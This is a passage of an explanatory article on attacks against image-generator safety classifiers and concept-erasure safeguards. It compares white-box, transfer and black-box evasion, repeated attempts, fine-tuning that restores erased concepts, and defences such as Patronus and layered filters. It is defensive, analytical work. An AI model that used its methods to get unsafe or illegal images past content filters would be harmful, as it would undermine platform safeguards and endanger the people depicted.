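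In Meta's 2024 test, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 91.6% of harmful replies. The newer figure's equal weighting of harm categories can't explain the gap, because the guard's F1 in 2024 was at least 0.698 in every category, which is possible only if it caught more than half of the harmful replies in each. The newer conversations must have been much harder, or Meta must have labeled them differently. The attack results come from conversations on which the guard missed only 6% of harmful replies before the attack, so they may not show how well it would do on harder ones. On conversations like those in the newer test, Llama Guard 4 misses more than half of the harmful replies even without an attack.

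Ordinary written prompts can also defeat text guards. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guards on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of those written for the study. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented harmful requests as business or research tasks.

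Chi and colleagues did not test whether attacks could make the guard flag safe conversations, which they thought did "not seem to be a useful goal" for an attacker. Shi and colleagues disagree, and have since studied such attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other guards that process images. Someone could use such an attack to disrupt a service or get another person's legitimate images blocked. The attack would be easier if the operator had lowered the blocking threshold in response to missed detections.

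## What the rest of the system changes

In most of the tests described so far, researchers gave the attacker a copy of the classifier and let them submit altered pictures to it directly. A working service may allow neither. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with what researchers assume. Companies generally either let people send inputs to a model and see its outputs, or gave them no access. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six kinds of attack they considered, including evasion, are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume more access than a real attacker would have.

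*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) makes a similar criticism and notes that deployed models are harder to attack because they are part of larger systems. It also points out that real attackers don't need their changes to be invisible. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter only needs it to stay recognisable. White-box tests with a small ε therefore give attackers more knowledge than most of them have, but restrict changes to the image more tightly than real attackers would.

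How far the laboratory results apply to a service depends mainly on whether the attacker can calculate or approximate the classifier's gradient and can change the pixels the classifier receives.

| Setting | What the user knows about the classifier | Can the user alter the picture before the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the user's own computer | Everything | Yes, but the user can also delete the check |
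| Hosted generator with a hidden filter built on a public model | Possibly the public part | Normally not |
| Hosted generator with a private classifier | Only its decisions | Normally not |
| Platform that screens uploads | Depends on the platform | Yes |

### When the user can delete the filter

A user who runs the system on a home computer can skip the output safety classifier, so they have no reason to attack it. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for a variant of Stable Diffusion with extra safeguards, describes what the program returns "if no safety check was performed" or if the user has disabled the safety guidance.

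The filter was also a late addition to Stable Diffusion. The model's developer, Stability AI, announced a controlled release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to the public 12 days later. According to Rando and colleagues, the filter was added only three days before the public release.

Some people go further than deleting a filter. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that people have already fine-tuned several image models to generate illegal content. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, says that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model's weights are public.

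Open models also limit what a hosted service's filter can achieve, because a person it blocks can switch to an open model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (November 2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, though it compared AI models in general, not image generators. A determined person with a good graphics card may therefore lose little by switching. The filter still stops the service itself from producing and distributing the pictures, and it still matters for the many users who would never install a generator. The large number of sexualised deepfakes made with Grok suggests that convenience matters a lot.

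### Why a prompt gives little control over pixels

A user of a hosted generator types a prompt, p. The service usually chooses the starting noise, z_T, runs the generator, G, and gives the result to its classifier before the user sees anything:

y = G(p, z_T), blocked if s(y) > τ

In the laboratory tests, the attacker starts with a finished picture, x, and chooses the change to every pixel value, whereas a user of the service chooses only the prompt. A colour picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million pixel values, and the attack moves many of them by 0.01 or so, each in a direction chosen using the classifier's gradient. A user can't control pixel values that precisely by choosing words. Even running the same prompt again with different noise usually changes most of the pixel values by much more than 0.01, in directions unrelated to the gradient.

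Even a user with a copy of the classifier would therefore gain little from it directly. The gradient shows which pixel changes would lower the score, but the user has no way to make them. Using the gradient to change the prompt instead would also require the generator's weights, and the new prompt would still have to consist of real words. Someone with both models could run the whole process on their own computer, but they would then already have the prohibited image and little need for the service.

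This reduces the risk but does not remove it. According to Han and Lee's summary of earlier research, published studies have reported evading whole pipelines, including their output checks.

Users can also simply ask again. A classifier that misses some unsafe pictures when nobody is attacking it will eventually miss one for a user who keeps trying. Suppose it misses 5% of them and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 unsafe pictures gets through is then

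1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that recognises one picture of a scene will probably recognise the next, so 64% is likely too high for someone who repeats the same request. But the calculation shows why the error rate for a single picture understates the risk from a patient user. The International AI Safety Report says that sophisticated attackers can get past the safeguards of AI models about half of the time if they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, the success rate would be only 6.7% per attempt.

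Users generally can't change the pixels that a safety classifier receives. The main exception is picture editing, where the user controls the upload that goes to the input check. The output check is less exposed because the generator draws a new picture from the upload, and a pattern of tiny changes is unlikely to survive intact. Tests in which the attacker alters a finished picture are therefore more relevant to a service's input check than to its output check, even if both use the same classifier.

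### OpenAI's layers

The International AI Safety Report describes a general move towards defence in depth, in which developers combine several safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI documented in September 2026, combines the three checks described earlier (refusal before generation, input blocking and output blocking) with monitoring. OpenAI trained the safety reasoning model behind input and output blocking to consider a prompt's intent as well as OpenAI's content policies. The model also analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt, to catch malicious edits. Monitoring continues after generation. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers, and it sometimes suspends accounts for persistent misuse.

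Monitoring makes repeated attempts riskier because a user who sends a service one forbidden request after another leaves a record. A researcher can run a classifier thousands of times on a private computer without anyone noticing.

In OpenAI's test of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the adversarial prompts across all categories ended in a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. For sexual content alone, the unsafe share was 0.52%. Excluding the safe pictures, about 4.7% of the remaining cases across all categories got past the safeguards.

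The previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, let through 1.64% on the same test. The difference between 1.64% and 1.09% is not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of progress. OpenAI also cautions that its automated labels may contain errors, and that the findings apply to one fixed set of prompts and one configuration of the safeguards.

These figures combine all the layers, so the output check could account for nearly all of the blocks or hardly any. OpenAI also reports no test that used the gradients of its safety reasoning model to alter a picture, so the 1.09% does not measure resistance to gradient-based attacks.

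### How much one layer contributes

OpenAI's card for the previous version, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), was more informative on this point. OpenAI generated pictures from adversarial prompts and had an automated grader judge each one ten times to decide which broke the rules. It then checked how many of the rule-breaking pictures each layer would have caught. It did this for both the ordinary "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws.

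| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Image check alone catches | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prompt check alone catches | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| At least one of them catches | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Both miss | 3.9% | 12.5% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a successful attack on the image check. Suppose the attack made that check miss every forbidden picture while the prompt check worked as before. In instant mode, the share of forbidden pictures that got through would rise from 3.9% to 22.8%, which is the share that the prompt check misses. In thinking mode, it would rise from 12.5% to 52.2%. As a share of all the pictures in the test, unsafe pictures shown would rise from 0.9% to 5.0% in instant mode and from 0.8% to 3.5% in thinking mode.

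The prompt check would still be useful, but the image check provides most of the protection against pictures that the generator has already produced. The estimate is also optimistic, because a person who had defeated the image check would choose prompts that looked harmless, and the prompt check would catch fewer of those.

The prompt check was much weaker in thinking mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe pictures, so it produced forbidden ones only 6.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in instant mode. The requests that still led to forbidden pictures were probably those whose wording revealed the least, which would make them harder for the prompt check to catch.

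Layers help most when they miss different things. In instant mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 2.9%, or 20 pictures. Both actually missed 27, so their errors overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. The overlap could be larger under a deliberate attack. These figures are also uncertain because the test could not count forbidden pictures that the grader failed to recognise.

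The two cards also give different results for ChatGPT Images 2.0. In the April 2026 test, unsafe pictures that would have reached users made up 0.9% of the total in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. In the September test, the figure was 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a change in the prompts or the grading could easily produce it. Small differences between such percentages are therefore a poor way to compare services.

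### From a public model to a hidden one

An operator may keep its classifier secret but build it on a public model, since training an image encoder from scratch is expensive. An attacker can then alter a picture to mislead the public model and hope that the change also misleads the hidden classifier, an effect researchers call transfer. For example, an attacker with access only to the LAION detector's public encoder could often mislead the detector.

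Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) made the most systematic measurement so far in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* Their detectors judge whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated. This task differs from judging whether a picture is safe, but both are choices between two labels. They trained 60 detectors, covering every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (the general training a network receives before its developers adapt it to a particular task) and five sets of training data. They then altered 2,000 manipulated pictures to mislead each detector in turn, and tested the results on all the others. The budget was 8/255, as in the tests of the LAION detector.

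The two attack methods had average success rates of 99.8% and nearly 100% against the detector that the researchers had used to make the changes. The averages fell to 7.2% and 19.5% against a different detector. An attacker who picked one stand-in model at random and submitted one altered picture would therefore usually fail.

Success varied widely around these averages, depending on the pair of detectors. When two detectors had the same kind of pretraining, success was 9 percentage points higher with one method and 21 points higher with the other, after controlling for other features they might share. When they had the same network design, it was 22 and 13 points higher. Mamede and colleagues infer that adapting a network to a new task doesn't erase the weaknesses it acquired in pretraining. An operator who uses a popular public encoder therefore exposes part of the classifier, even if the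 rest stays private.

Mamede and colleagues also calculated how well an attacker could do by trying many stand-in detectors. They counted a picture as a success if any version made on the other detectors misled the target. The average success rate was 96.4%, but it fell to 64.5% when they left out stand-ins that shared the target's network design or its complete training data.

The 64.5% figure shows how a hidden detector can fail even against models that differ from it in important ways, but it needs careful reading:

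- It is an upper bound, because it assumes that the attacker finds out which version works. The design of the experiment implies 60 to 80 altered versions of each picture. A platform that received dozens of near-copies of one forbidden picture would have a good chance of noticing.
- The researchers did not leave out stand-ins with the same pretraining as the target. The figure therefore suits a hidden filter built on a public model better than one that an operator has trained privately from the beginning, for which it would probably be lower.
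- The detectors were fairly weak to begin with. On a mixed set of manipulations, they averaged 0.753 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers counted only pictures that the target had classified correctly before the attack, but some of those correct answers may have been close to the threshold.

Earlier tests on commercial services had similar results. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) altered pictures using their own models and sent them to image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. The attacks performed poorly on average, but every kind worked some of the time, and some setups were much more reliable than others. The tasks were recognising objects and classifying gender, and all four companies may have changed their models since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that altered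 pictures made with public CLIP models also misled closed commercial models.

### When the whole classifier is private

If an operator has trained its own classifier and published nothing about it, an attacker can observe only its decisions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy mentioned earlier, describes methods that search for a damaging change by submitting many slightly different inputs and comparing the answers. Some use the model's scores to estimate its gradient, while others need only the final label. Recent methods can succeed with relatively few queries, typically fewer than 1,000.

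An attack that needs a thousand queries is easy to run in a laboratory but may be impractical against a deployed system. Grosse and colleagues found that research on black-box evasion tends to assume more queries than real systems allow. Image generators add another obstacle because users can't submit pictures of their choice to the output check. Each request produces a new picture and at most one refusal, and the user may not know whether the prompt check or the output check caused it. An operator that returns the same message for every refusal reveals less than one that names the layer or reports a score.

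Of the four settings, a private classifier on a hosted generator is therefore the hardest to attack with gradients. Users can still find prompts that exploit the classifier's ordinary errors, and the operator can't tell from the absence of gradient-based attacks whether the classifier would withstand one. Its resistance would start to matter if the weights leaked or if the operator began using the same classifier to screen uploads.

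### Platforms that screen uploads

When a social network or image-hosting site screens uploads, the attacker already has the picture, may have made it on a home computer with no filter, and can alter it freely before submitting it. Unlike someone attacking a generator's filter, this attacker wants to publish the picture rather than obtain it, so having an open model at home doesn't remove the need to get past the platform's filter.

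The laboratory tests match this setting fairly closely. If the platform runs a public classifier unmodified, the attacker has white-box access, and the very low robust accuracies from UnsafeBench are a reasonable guide. If the platform has built a private classifier on a public encoder, the transfer results are more relevant. In both cases the attacker can usually tell whether the picture got through by checking whether it appears on the site.

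Many platforms resize and recompress pictures, which can disturb an attacker's small changes, although a test that skips this step can't measure by how much. Platforms can also count failed uploads, delay publication or check a picture again later with a newer classifier. Each of these measures gives the attacker less feedback or less certainty, but none makes the classifier itself more robust.

The platform also doesn't normally have the prompt, which the generator's operator had, so it can't check the prompt and picture together. It may know where the picture came from. OpenAI, for example, attaches standard origin data to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5 and embeds an invisible watermark. These can show that a picture is AI-generated, but not whether the platform's rules allow it, and pictures generated on a home computer may carry neither.

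### What real attackers have done

If gradient-based attacks on filters were common, some evidence of them should have appeared by now. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe one case from the paper, a commercial system that looked for phishing sites by analysing images of web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the system's image classifier had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 that had been altered to avoid detection. The attackers had used simple edits, such as cropping and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

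That sample contained only pages the classifier was uncertain about. A successful gradient-based attack can produce a confident wrong answer, and the analysts would never have seen a page that the classifier confidently passed. The case is good evidence that simple tactics are common, but not that sophisticated ones are absent.

In another example, ID.me, which checks people's identities for US government agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition system in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues also list successful attacks on commercial malware and email filters, but researchers carried those out as demonstrations.

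In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on network intrusion detection, repeated the observation that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. Network traffic is harder to attack than a picture because an attacker can't change it freely without breaking the connection. An intruder also has no copy of the detector and no convenient way to query it. The observation therefore applies best to hosted generators with private filters, and much less to a site that screens uploads with a public classifier.

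*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented cases and argues that defenders can often reduce the risk with measures outside machine learning. For an image service, these could include keeping the picture on the server until the safety check is complete, limiting the number of attempts and requiring an account. These measures cost less than retraining a classifier, and most also help against people who attack only through prompts.

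Attacks can become easier, however. Calculating a gradient takes a few lines of ordinary code, and one person who does the difficult part can share a tool with thousands who don't understand it. The lack of known cases justifies defending against simple tactics first, but it is a weaker reason for an upload platform to assume that nobody will ever try anything else.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Rando and colleagues regard the lack of documentation for the Stable Diffusion filter as a failure in itself. People who built applications on Stable Diffusion could not easily see that the filter ignored violence, so they had no reason to add their own check. Secrecy can also hide censorship, since outsiders can't tell which ideas a hidden list forbids. Rando and colleagues similarly criticize OpenAI for describing the filter for its earlier DALL·E generator in general terms without listing the exact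 concepts it blocked.

Drawing on computer security, they propose that developers document their safety measures, publish and update an analysis of known weaknesses, and give outsiders a contact for reporting new ones. These proposals follow the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if its design is public.

Rando and colleagues accept that hiding the filter's concepts spares users the explicit terms, but think the drawbacks outweigh this benefit.

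A better argument for withholding a classifier's weights is that it denies attackers the exact gradient. The transfer results above show that this helps, though less when the attacker has the target's encoder, as with the LAION detector.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly here. A cipher's design can be public because its security rests on a secret key, and an almost correct key is useless. Secret weights are a poor substitute for a key because an attacker can use a similar classifier to craft attacks that can transfer to the real one. Weights are also harder to replace. An operator can change a key in seconds, but a new classifier takes time to train and may keep many of the old one's weaknesses if it starts from the same public encoder. Still, once a current classifier's weights are public, attacks can make it fail on nearly all the images it used to classify correctly, so an operator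 that screens uploads would be unwise to publish the weights just to satisfy the principle.

Treating documentation and weights separately resolves much of the dispute. Rando and colleagues want safety measures to be "fully open", but most of what they ask for doesn't require releasing a model. An operator can say which kinds of content its classifier covers, how often it errs in each category, and where to report a failure, without giving anyone access to its gradients. The hardest request to meet is the public list of known weaknesses. Software companies publish such lists because they can usually fix a fault first. A classifier's weakness may have no equivalent fix, so an operator might reasonably describe it in general terms and withhold the examples.

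How much secrecy helps also depends on the setting. It offers no protection when people run the filter on their own computers, and fairly little on a hosted generator whose users can't alter the pixels. It helps most on an upload platform, though even there it only delays attackers and makes them work harder, and Mamede and colleagues warn that hiding a model's details doesn't establish that it is robust.

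Outsiders can test a system without its weights being made public. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* welcomes provisions in the UK's Crime and Policing Bill that allow designated bodies, including the IWF, to test AI models. With enough access, these testers could examine a private filter under close to worst-case conditions and report the result. An operator can do the same with its own classifier, since it already has the gradients. Meta published a test of this kind for Llama Guard 3 Vision, but neither of OpenAI's two cards includes one.

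## How this differs from attacks on the generator's own safety training

An internal safeguard is meant to keep the generator from making an unsafe picture, whereas an output safety classifier judges the finished picture. Defeating the classifier is a different task from defeating the safeguard, and a fix for one may not help the other.

### Removing a concept from the weights

Most internal safeguards edit the weights of a finished generator, because training a new one on cleaned data is expensive. ESD, a method from 2023 that later papers often use for comparison, retrains part of the denoising network. Let e₀ be the noise that the original network predicts without a prompt, and e_c the noise it predicts when the prompt names an unwanted concept. The difference e_c − e₀ shows which way the concept pulls the picture. As Zhang and colleagues explain, ESD trains the network to predict something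 else for that concept:

e* = e₀ − η(e_c − e₀)

The number η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose one entry of the prediction is 0.20 without a prompt and 0.50 with the concept, and η = 1. The new target is 0.20 − 1 × (0.50 − 0.20) = −0.10, so naming the concept now pushes the picture away from it.

UCE edits only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of a prompt influence the picture. It solves an equation for new weights that give the unwanted word roughly the same effect as a harmless one, while other words keep their own effects.

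Both methods change how the network responds to particular words, but the network may still be able to draw the subject when prompted with other words. Attacks on internal safeguards search for such words. Of the 17 editing methods that Zhang and colleagues compare, only three also train the model against adversarial prompts.

Some newer methods edit the text encoder instead. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain it on pairs of prompts that are alike except that one contains the unwanted concept. A second network tries to tell the two embeddings apart, and the encoder learns to make that impossible. If the rest of the generator can't distinguish an unsafe prompt from its safe partner, it should draw the same kind of picture for both. Farashah and colleagues prove a bound:

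R_unsafe ≤ R_safe + d/2

R_unsafe and R_safe are the shares of unsafe and safe prompts that lead to the unwanted content. The quantity d measures how well the best classifier of a given kind could separate the embeddings of unsafe prompts from those of safe ones, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If R_safe is 1% and d is 0.1, at most 6% of the unsafe prompts can lead to the unwanted content. But d describes a whole collection of prompts, and an attacker can pick a prompt that the collection doesn't represent.

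TEA does not change the network that generates the image, so anyone who has the weights can restore the original model by putting the original encoder back.

### Steering the picture and cleaning the prompt's embedding

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) pushes each noise prediction away from a list of unwanted concepts while the picture is being generated, without changing any of the model's weights. ESD makes a similar change permanently, through training, whereas SLD's extra calculation slows the generation of every picture. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) measured 3.8 seconds per picture with SLD's strongest setting, compared with 2.8 seconds for both the unprotected model and ESD.

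A third approach cleans the prompt's embedding before it reaches the denoising network. In *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) add a small network called Embedding Sanitizer after the text encoder. It scores each token for how much it contributes to unsafe content, then alters the high-scoring tokens strongly and the others hardly at all. They trained it only on text, using pairs of prompts in which a harmless word replaces an unsafe one. An operator can use the scores to see which word contributed most to the unsafe content, and can adjust the strength of the changes. The generator can still draw everything it could before, so this protects a hosted service but not a downloaded model.

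In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare the prompt's embedding with groups of harmful and harmless prompts, rather than with one forbidden concept at a time. If it matches a harmful group, their system finds the part of the picture that contributes most to the match and changes only that part. They argue that an attacker can learn where the boundary lies from blocking, but not from an edited picture. An attacker can probably still learn something from the edited picture, since anyone can see whether it shows what they asked for.

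Farashah and colleagues compared several of these methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using three existing collections of adversarial prompts meant to produce nudity:

| Safeguard | What it changes | Prompts that succeeded, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 92.6% |
| SLD, strong setting | Generation process | 82.3% |
| SAFREE | Prompt embedding and generation process | 55.6% |
| UCE | Denoising network | 43.4% |
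| ESD | Denoising network | 32.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.4% |
| TEA | Text encoder | 1.1% |

TEA, which edits the text encoder, did best here, though it still let 7.5% of the prompts succeed on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Ready-made prompts are also a weaker test than prompts tuned to the safeguard. GLoCE, another method in the study, let only 3.1% of the ready-made prompts succeed, but 38% succeeded when the attacker had full access to the model, compared with 4% for TEA.

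### What ordinary retraining brings back

Many people who download a generator fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own pictures. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, removed the concept of a gun from Stable Diffusion with several methods, including ESD and UCE. They then taught each edited model to draw a particular dog from four photographs that had nothing to do with guns. After one common kind of fine-tuning, the success rate for generating guns rose from 2% to 24% for ESD and from 8% to 10% for UCE.

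Adversarial prompts gave mixed results. For ESD, their success rate rose from 20% to 51% in one test and fell from 47% to 24% in another. Evidently, a single test isn't enough to predict how fine-tuning will disturb an edit.

Li and colleagues' own method, SHACE, leaves 30 of the network's attention heads unedited. Attention heads are small units that help connect the words of the prompt to the picture, and SHACE picks those that change least in ordinary fine-tuning. The rate rose from 0% to 6% with SHACE and from 0% to 34% without any protected heads. But protecting 30 heads chosen at random worked just as well on this measure (2% to 4%), so the choice of heads may matter less than limiting the edit at all. Choosing them carefully did help against adversarial prompts, mostly by making the edit stronger to begin with.

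Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor existing ones offer a general guarantee when someone fine-tunes a model on pictures of the erased concept itself.

### The two attacks side by side

| | Attack on the output safety classifier | Attack on an internal safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Which model supplies the gradient | The classifier, or a similar one | The generator or its text encoder, if the attacker uses gradients at all |
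| What the attacker varies | The pixels of a finished picture | The prompt or, for someone who holds them, the generator's weights |
| What stays fixed | The classifier's weights and what the picture shows | The content the attacker wants and, in a prompt attack, the generator's weights |
| What counts as success | The verdict changes from unsafe to safe | The generator produces the suppressed content again |
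| Which repair helps | Training the classifier on altered pictures | Training the generator against adversarial prompts, or making its weights harder to retrain |

An attack on the classifier starts with an unsafe picture and only has to change the label the classifier gives it. Attacking the generator's safety training means changing its output from a harmless picture to a forbidden one, so ε, the limit on how much the picture may change, has no role.

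A hosted service with both an internal safeguard and an output classifier shows an unsafe picture only if both fail. Suppose 5% of hostile prompts get past the internal safeguard, and the classifier misses 10% of the resulting pictures. Users then see an unsafe picture for 0.5% of hostile prompts. An attack that made the classifier miss every unsafe picture would raise the share only to 5%, because the internal safeguard would still block the other 95% of prompts. An attack that instead got 90% of prompts past the internal safeguard would raise it to 9%, and combining the two attacks would raise it to 90%.

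Real failures are probably less independent than this, because the pictures that get past an internal safeguard may be unusual ones that the classifier is also more likely to misclassify.

In other settings, an attacker needs only one of the two attacks. Someone uploading images to a website needs to attack only the classifier, while someone running open weights at home needs to attack only the generator's internal safeguard.

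### Patronus, a filter inside the decoder

*PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents an internal safeguard for models whose users have the weights. Such users can delete an ordinary output filter and still generate pictures. Patronus therefore trains the decoder D, which the model needs to produce any picture, to do the filter's job. The trained decoder handles safe content normally and turns unsafe content into a nearly black picture.

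The training loss has one part for each case:

‖D(z_safe) − x_safe‖² + ‖φ(D(z_unsafe)) − φ(black)‖²

The first part is small when the decoder reproduces a safe picture x_safe from its compressed version z_safe. The second is small when the output for an unsafe picture resembles a black one. This resemblance is measured through φ, a list of visual features from an existing image-recognition network, because requiring every pixel to be black would degrade ordinary pictures more. Compressed versions of real photographs differ somewhat from what the denoising network produces, so the researchers trained the decoder on both. The decoder never receives the prompt, so unusual wording can't affect it directly.

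A second stage makes this behaviour hard to undo. The researchers fine-tune a temporary copy of the decoder on unsafe pictures, as an attacker would, and check whether it starts to show them. They then adjust the real decoder so that the next copy will be worse at showing them, and repeat the cycle with different simulated attackers. They train the denoising network the same way. A further loss on harmless pictures keeps the model useful.

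Li and colleagues tested Patronus on three sets of prompts from earlier work. They made five pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if human evaluators found any of them unsafe. Between 40% and 85% of prompts succeeded with the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, between 5% and 28% with ESD, and between 1% and 3% with Patronus. About 1% of harmless prompts triggered the safeguard by mistake, and a standard measure of picture quality hardly changed.

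The researchers then fine-tuned the protected models on 200 unsafe pictures with captions. ESD and another method, SafeGen, failed within about ten training steps, while Patronus kept producing blank pictures. Patronus began to produce unsafe pictures occasionally only when the attacker used more than about 2,000 pictures and 500 steps. By the researchers' count, breaking it takes 10 times the data and 25 times the computation needed to break the older methods.

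That is a clear improvement, but the remaining obstacle is modest. Li, Xiong and colleagues used 200 to 600 steps to teach a model to generate one particular dog, so 500 steps is normal for a hobbyist project, although steps in the two studies may differ in size. Collecting the pictures is probably harder than the computing. Patronus's developers accept that nobody can stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could train a new model from scratch.

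The tests leave other gaps. The main results are for sexual content on one old model, with a smaller experiment on milder sexual content and weapons. The prompts came from existing attack suites, and the attacks tailored to Patronus all changed its weights, so it is unclear how well the decoder would work against prompts tuned to defeat it. With some training methods, the fine-tuned denoising network nearly matched the original model's performance on unsafe pictures. The original Stable Diffusion v1.4 is already public, so a method like this can only protect models that have not already been released without it.

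### Safety classifiers as judges

Researchers can tell whether an attack on a classifier worked from the classifier's output, but to tell whether an attack on a generator worked, they have to check the images for forbidden content. Studies of internal safeguards produce thousands of images, so most use an output safety classifier to check them, usually NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for other harms. Errors by these classifiers therefore introduce errors into the studies' findings about generators.

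*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) calls NudeNet the standard evaluator in the field but notes its limitations on synthetic images. NudeNet's low F1 on AI-generated images in UnsafeBench is consistent with this. According to *VisualErase* (2026), false alarms can come from blur, armour, male torsos, fully covered people and puppets.

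Papers also use different NudeNet settings. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure* counts a picture as unsafe if NudeNet's confidence reaches 0.7. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.45 and counts bare male chests, which the first paper leaves out. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce the false alarms that occur at lower thresholds. Success rates of 10% in one of these papers and 20% in another may therefore describe equally safe generators.

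*Example-Based Spatial Guidance* also scored the same pictures with NudeNet or Q16 and with a vision-language model. It cautions that when these evaluators rank methods differently, the rankings alone can't show which evaluator is right.

To build a better judge, *VisualErase* combines NudeNet's confidence with LlavaGuard's answers to two questions. On 83 labelled pictures, the judge caught 15 of the 19 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged none of the 64 safe ones. With so few pictures, its true catch rate could be between about 54% and 94%, and its false alarm rate could be as high as 4.6%. *VisualErase* also chose the judge's thresholds on the same 83 pictures, which tends to make the results look better than they are.

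### DiSCO and the fall from 32.9% to 18.8%

DiSCO shows how much can depend on the judge. It works from outside the generator, by adding words to the prompt of a picture that a safety check has flagged. To choose the words, it generates 180 quick draft pictures and compares each one's CLIP embedding with examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. With its default settings, the score of a draft is

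J = ½ × (average similarity to safe examples) − ½ × (average similarity to unsafe examples)

DiSCO keeps the highest-scoring additions and then makes a final picture. The search takes about 72 to 140 seconds per flagged prompt. The added words occasionally introduce a popular cartoon character that dominates the picture.

Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues tested DiSCO on four unprotected generators and four versions of Stable Diffusion with internal safeguards, using four sets of adversarial prompts. On average, NudeNet flagged 32.9% of the images without DiSCO and 18.8% with it. The relative reduction was 52.5% for the protected versions and 37.3% for the unprotected generators.

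The test used NudeNet both to select the pictures DiSCO would try to fix and to check the results. Pictures that NudeNet didn't flag stayed unchanged and counted as safe both before and after, even if they were unsafe. Only flagged pictures were regenerated and checked again, so almost any change to their prompts would lower the reported rate.

In their own comparison, the researchers added random words instead of chosen ones to 340 prompts whose first picture NudeNet had flagged. NudeNet flagged 73.2% of the new pictures, compared with 63.1% for DiSCO, so random words achieved nearly three quarters of DiSCO's reduction. Some of the unflagged pictures may really have been safe, while others may have replaced pictures that NudeNet had flagged wrongly or may have been unsafe pictures that it missed.

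Adding a second classifier can also reverse a result. In another experiment, the researchers used an attack that rewrites prompts to bring out nudity. On the unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4, the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged rose from 24.5% to 38.5%, while the share that Q16 flagged fell from 22.0% to 13.4%. The two rates moved in opposite directions on all eight systems. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues suggest that the attack brought out more nudity at the expense of the other harms that Q16 detects. If so, both classifiers may have been right, since they detect different things, but a paper that used only Q16 could have reported that the attack made the generator safer.

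Both rates fell on every system when DiSCO was added to the attacked prompts, which is better evidence than a drop from either judge alone. But Q16 works from CLIP embeddings, so it is not a fully independent check on a method that uses CLIP embeddings to search for pictures.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct its report. Take an invented judge that catches 60% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It flags 20% of a generator's pictures. If p is the true share of unsafe pictures, then

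0.20 = 0.60p + 0.05(1 − p)

p = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The true rate is about 27%, a third higher than the reported one. Out of 1,000 pictures, 273 are unsafe. The judge flags 164 of those, misses 109, and wrongly flags 36 safe ones.

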